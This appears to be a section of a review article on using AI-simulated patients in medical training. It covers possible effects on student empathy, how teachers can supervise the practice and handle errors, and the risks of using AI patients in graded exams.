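Research has found that some users of companion chatbots are dismissive or offensive towards them, and He and colleagues worry that students who practise alone with AI patients could carry the same manner over to real patients. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* cites a study in which students trained mainly through simulation scored lower on compassion than students trained at the bedside. The study shows that a teaching method can have side effects that a test of skills wouldn't reveal,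 but it concerned simulation in general, so it doesn't show that AI patients have this effect.

The form of the patient may also matter. In *Self-experienced empathetic behaviour patterns in medical students during virtual patient encounters*, students said they felt more empathy for a robot patient with a face than for a patient on a computer screen. This finding is self-reported, but it suggests that typing to a patient is weak practice for responding to distress.

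Some results are evidence against a large average harm from practising with AI patients. On SEGUE, a student earns each of the 17 content points by doing something once, but each of the 8 process points requires good behaviour throughout, so a single leading question loses one. The process items are the most likely to expose bad habits, and on these the students who practised with AI patients averaged 5.98 points and the others 5.60. That difference wasn't significant, and the AI group's clear advantage was in content. In He and colleagues' study, the AI group scored 1.13 points higher out of 40 for interviewing skills.

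Averages can't settle the question, though. Suppose 100 students practise with an AI patient. Eighty learn to ask more complete questions and gain 2 points each, while twenty stop listening properly and lose 3 points each. The average still rises:

- average change = (80 × 2 − 20 × 3) ÷ 100 = +1 point

The same thing can happen within one student's score. A student who gains two content items and loses one process item scores one point higher on the checklist but may be worse at talking with a frightened patient. An exam also can't detect a student's false belief about lung cancer if none of its stations involves a cough.

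Researchers could look for these harms without running new trials. They could report how many students' scores fell and give separate results for empathy and follow-up questions. An exam could also include a patient whose first answer is incomplete, and another whose symptoms aren't typical of the disease.

### Supervising the practice

A teacher should interview the AI patient before any learner does, even if a specialist has already approved the case file. In *Development and pilot evaluation of a large language model-based clinical simulation system* (Maimaris, Tedino and colleagues, 2026), a gastroenterologist checked 20 written cases and found no medical errors. Two trainee specialists then worked through every case with a Gemini 2.0 Flash patient and reported problems in 9 of 40 runs. The software left out test results they had asked for, supplied others they hadn't, or answered inappropriately.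 After the team made adjustments, six more trainees ran the same cases and found no further significant problems.

Learners will still find faults that the testers missed, so they need an easy way to report them. A button beside each reply would be enough, if it saves the transcript with the case and model version. Someone has to read the reports and correct the case, or the next learner will meet the same fault.

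Learners should also know in advance that the patient can be wrong. But if the warning is too strong, they may blame the software whenever the patient says something inconvenient. Real patients contradict themselves too, and learners need to practise sorting that out. The instructions could say:

> This patient is a computer program and sometimes gets facts wrong. If an answer seems odd, ask again in different words, as you would in a clinic. If it still seems odd, report it after the interview.

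A teacher can correct errors in the debrief, a discussion after the interview. Maimaris and colleagues' software has a button that reveals the case file after the interview, so the learner can compare it with what the patient said. If the grocery worker claimed to have started lisinopril three months ago, the learner will see that the start date in the file is six years ago. The teacher can then confirm that suspecting the tablet was good reasoning from a false answer. Without that discussion, the learner might conclude that the reasoning was wrong.

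Automatic feedback can't fully replace the teacher. Weisman, Sugarman and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a GPT-4–Powered Virtual Simulated Patient and Communication Training Platform*, built a simulated patient who is waiting to hear about an abnormal mammogram. GPT-4's feedback quoted the learner and identified real strengths and weaknesses, but it sometimes misjudged whether the learner had followed the recommended steps for giving bad news. A program that reads only the transcript also can't detect a false answer from the patient.

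Teachers don't have time to discuss every interview a student does at home, but they could cover the reported replies and a few transcripts in a weekly group session and give weaker students extra time. In He and colleagues' full sample, students with the best earlier scores gained about 7 points from AI practice, while the rest gained less than 2. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it makes sense, since a student who doesn't know why a question matters will learn little from being told they forgot to ask it.

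Students should still do some practice with human performers, who are better for breaking bad news, sitting through silences, and reading a face or a posture. In Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Virtual patients and standardized patients combined training*, 40 students who trained with both AI and human patients for four weeks improved more than 40 who trained with human patients alone. If the combined group also had more practice, that could explain the result.

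Using AI patients for routine questions also spares people the strain of playing patients. All four students who played patients in the SEGUE trial refused to do it again, and one reported becoming anxious because the learners were nervous.

### Use in graded exams

The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) says that performers can adapt to the learner when teaching, but should behave in a highly repeatable way in high-stakes assessments, so that each learner gets "a fair and equal chance". The association wrote this about human performers, but it is a sensible standard for software too.

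In exams, AI patients don't tire over a long day, and every interview leaves a full transcript that a candidate can use in an appeal. Exams with human performers are also worse when too few performers are available. In the SEGUE trial, six performers handled more than 80 students, and some interviews lasted under five minutes, although the checklist calls for 10 to 15.

Against this, an AI patient doesn't give every candidate the same answers, even with an identical prompt, and one wrong answer can cost marks. Suppose 1% of interviews contain an error that affects the mark, and 200 candidates take the exam:

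- candidates affected, on average = 200 × 0.01 = 2
- chance that at least one is affected = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

A school would struggle to show that its AI patient is even that reliable. Sixty error-free test interviews would rule out only error rates above about 5%, or ten candidates in 200. Human performers also make mistakes, so the fair test is whether the software makes fewer, and none of the trials above compared the two.

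*Voices of Innovation* describes a nursing school in the United Arab Emirates that used AI patients in an assessed mental-health OSCE. Each student received a random case from a prepared set and had five minutes to read it before talking with the patient aloud. The school scored communication with a structured rubric. At a second station, students answered questions about the diagnosis, medicines and nursing care.

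That second station is a good safeguard, because a strange reply from the patient can't affect it. Giving candidates different cases is riskier. In an exam with human patients, He and colleagues also assigned cases at random, and students who got the heart disease case scored about 16 points lower than those who got pneumonia. That gap is four times the benefit they found from AI practice. A school that assigns cases at random has to adjust the marks for difficulty, whether the patients are human or AI.

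Practice scores aren't a good substitute for an exam either. *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores* compared 473 students' practice scores with their results at a history-taking station and found a rank correlation of only 0.39. Practice scores could help a teacher spot struggling students, but they would rank too many students wrongly to serve as grades.

The Society for Simulation in Healthcare has published broader guidance. In *Future Directions for Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Simulation-Based Healthcare Education*, Patel, Bajwa and colleagues (2025) list errors that sound convincing, bias and weak data protection among the problems to solve. They want institutions to monitor for bias, train their teachers and take responsibility for how they use AI. They also call for policy templates on restrictions and oversight, so for now a school has to write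 most of its exam rules itself.

Most schools should, for now, keep AI patients out of exams that decide whether a student progresses. A school that uses one anyway should give every candidate the same case on a fixed version of the model, and have people mark the exam. Before the school releases the results, a clinician should compare the transcript of every failing or borderline candidate with the case file. Anyone who lost marks because the AI patient made an error should get another attempt, with a person playing the patient.
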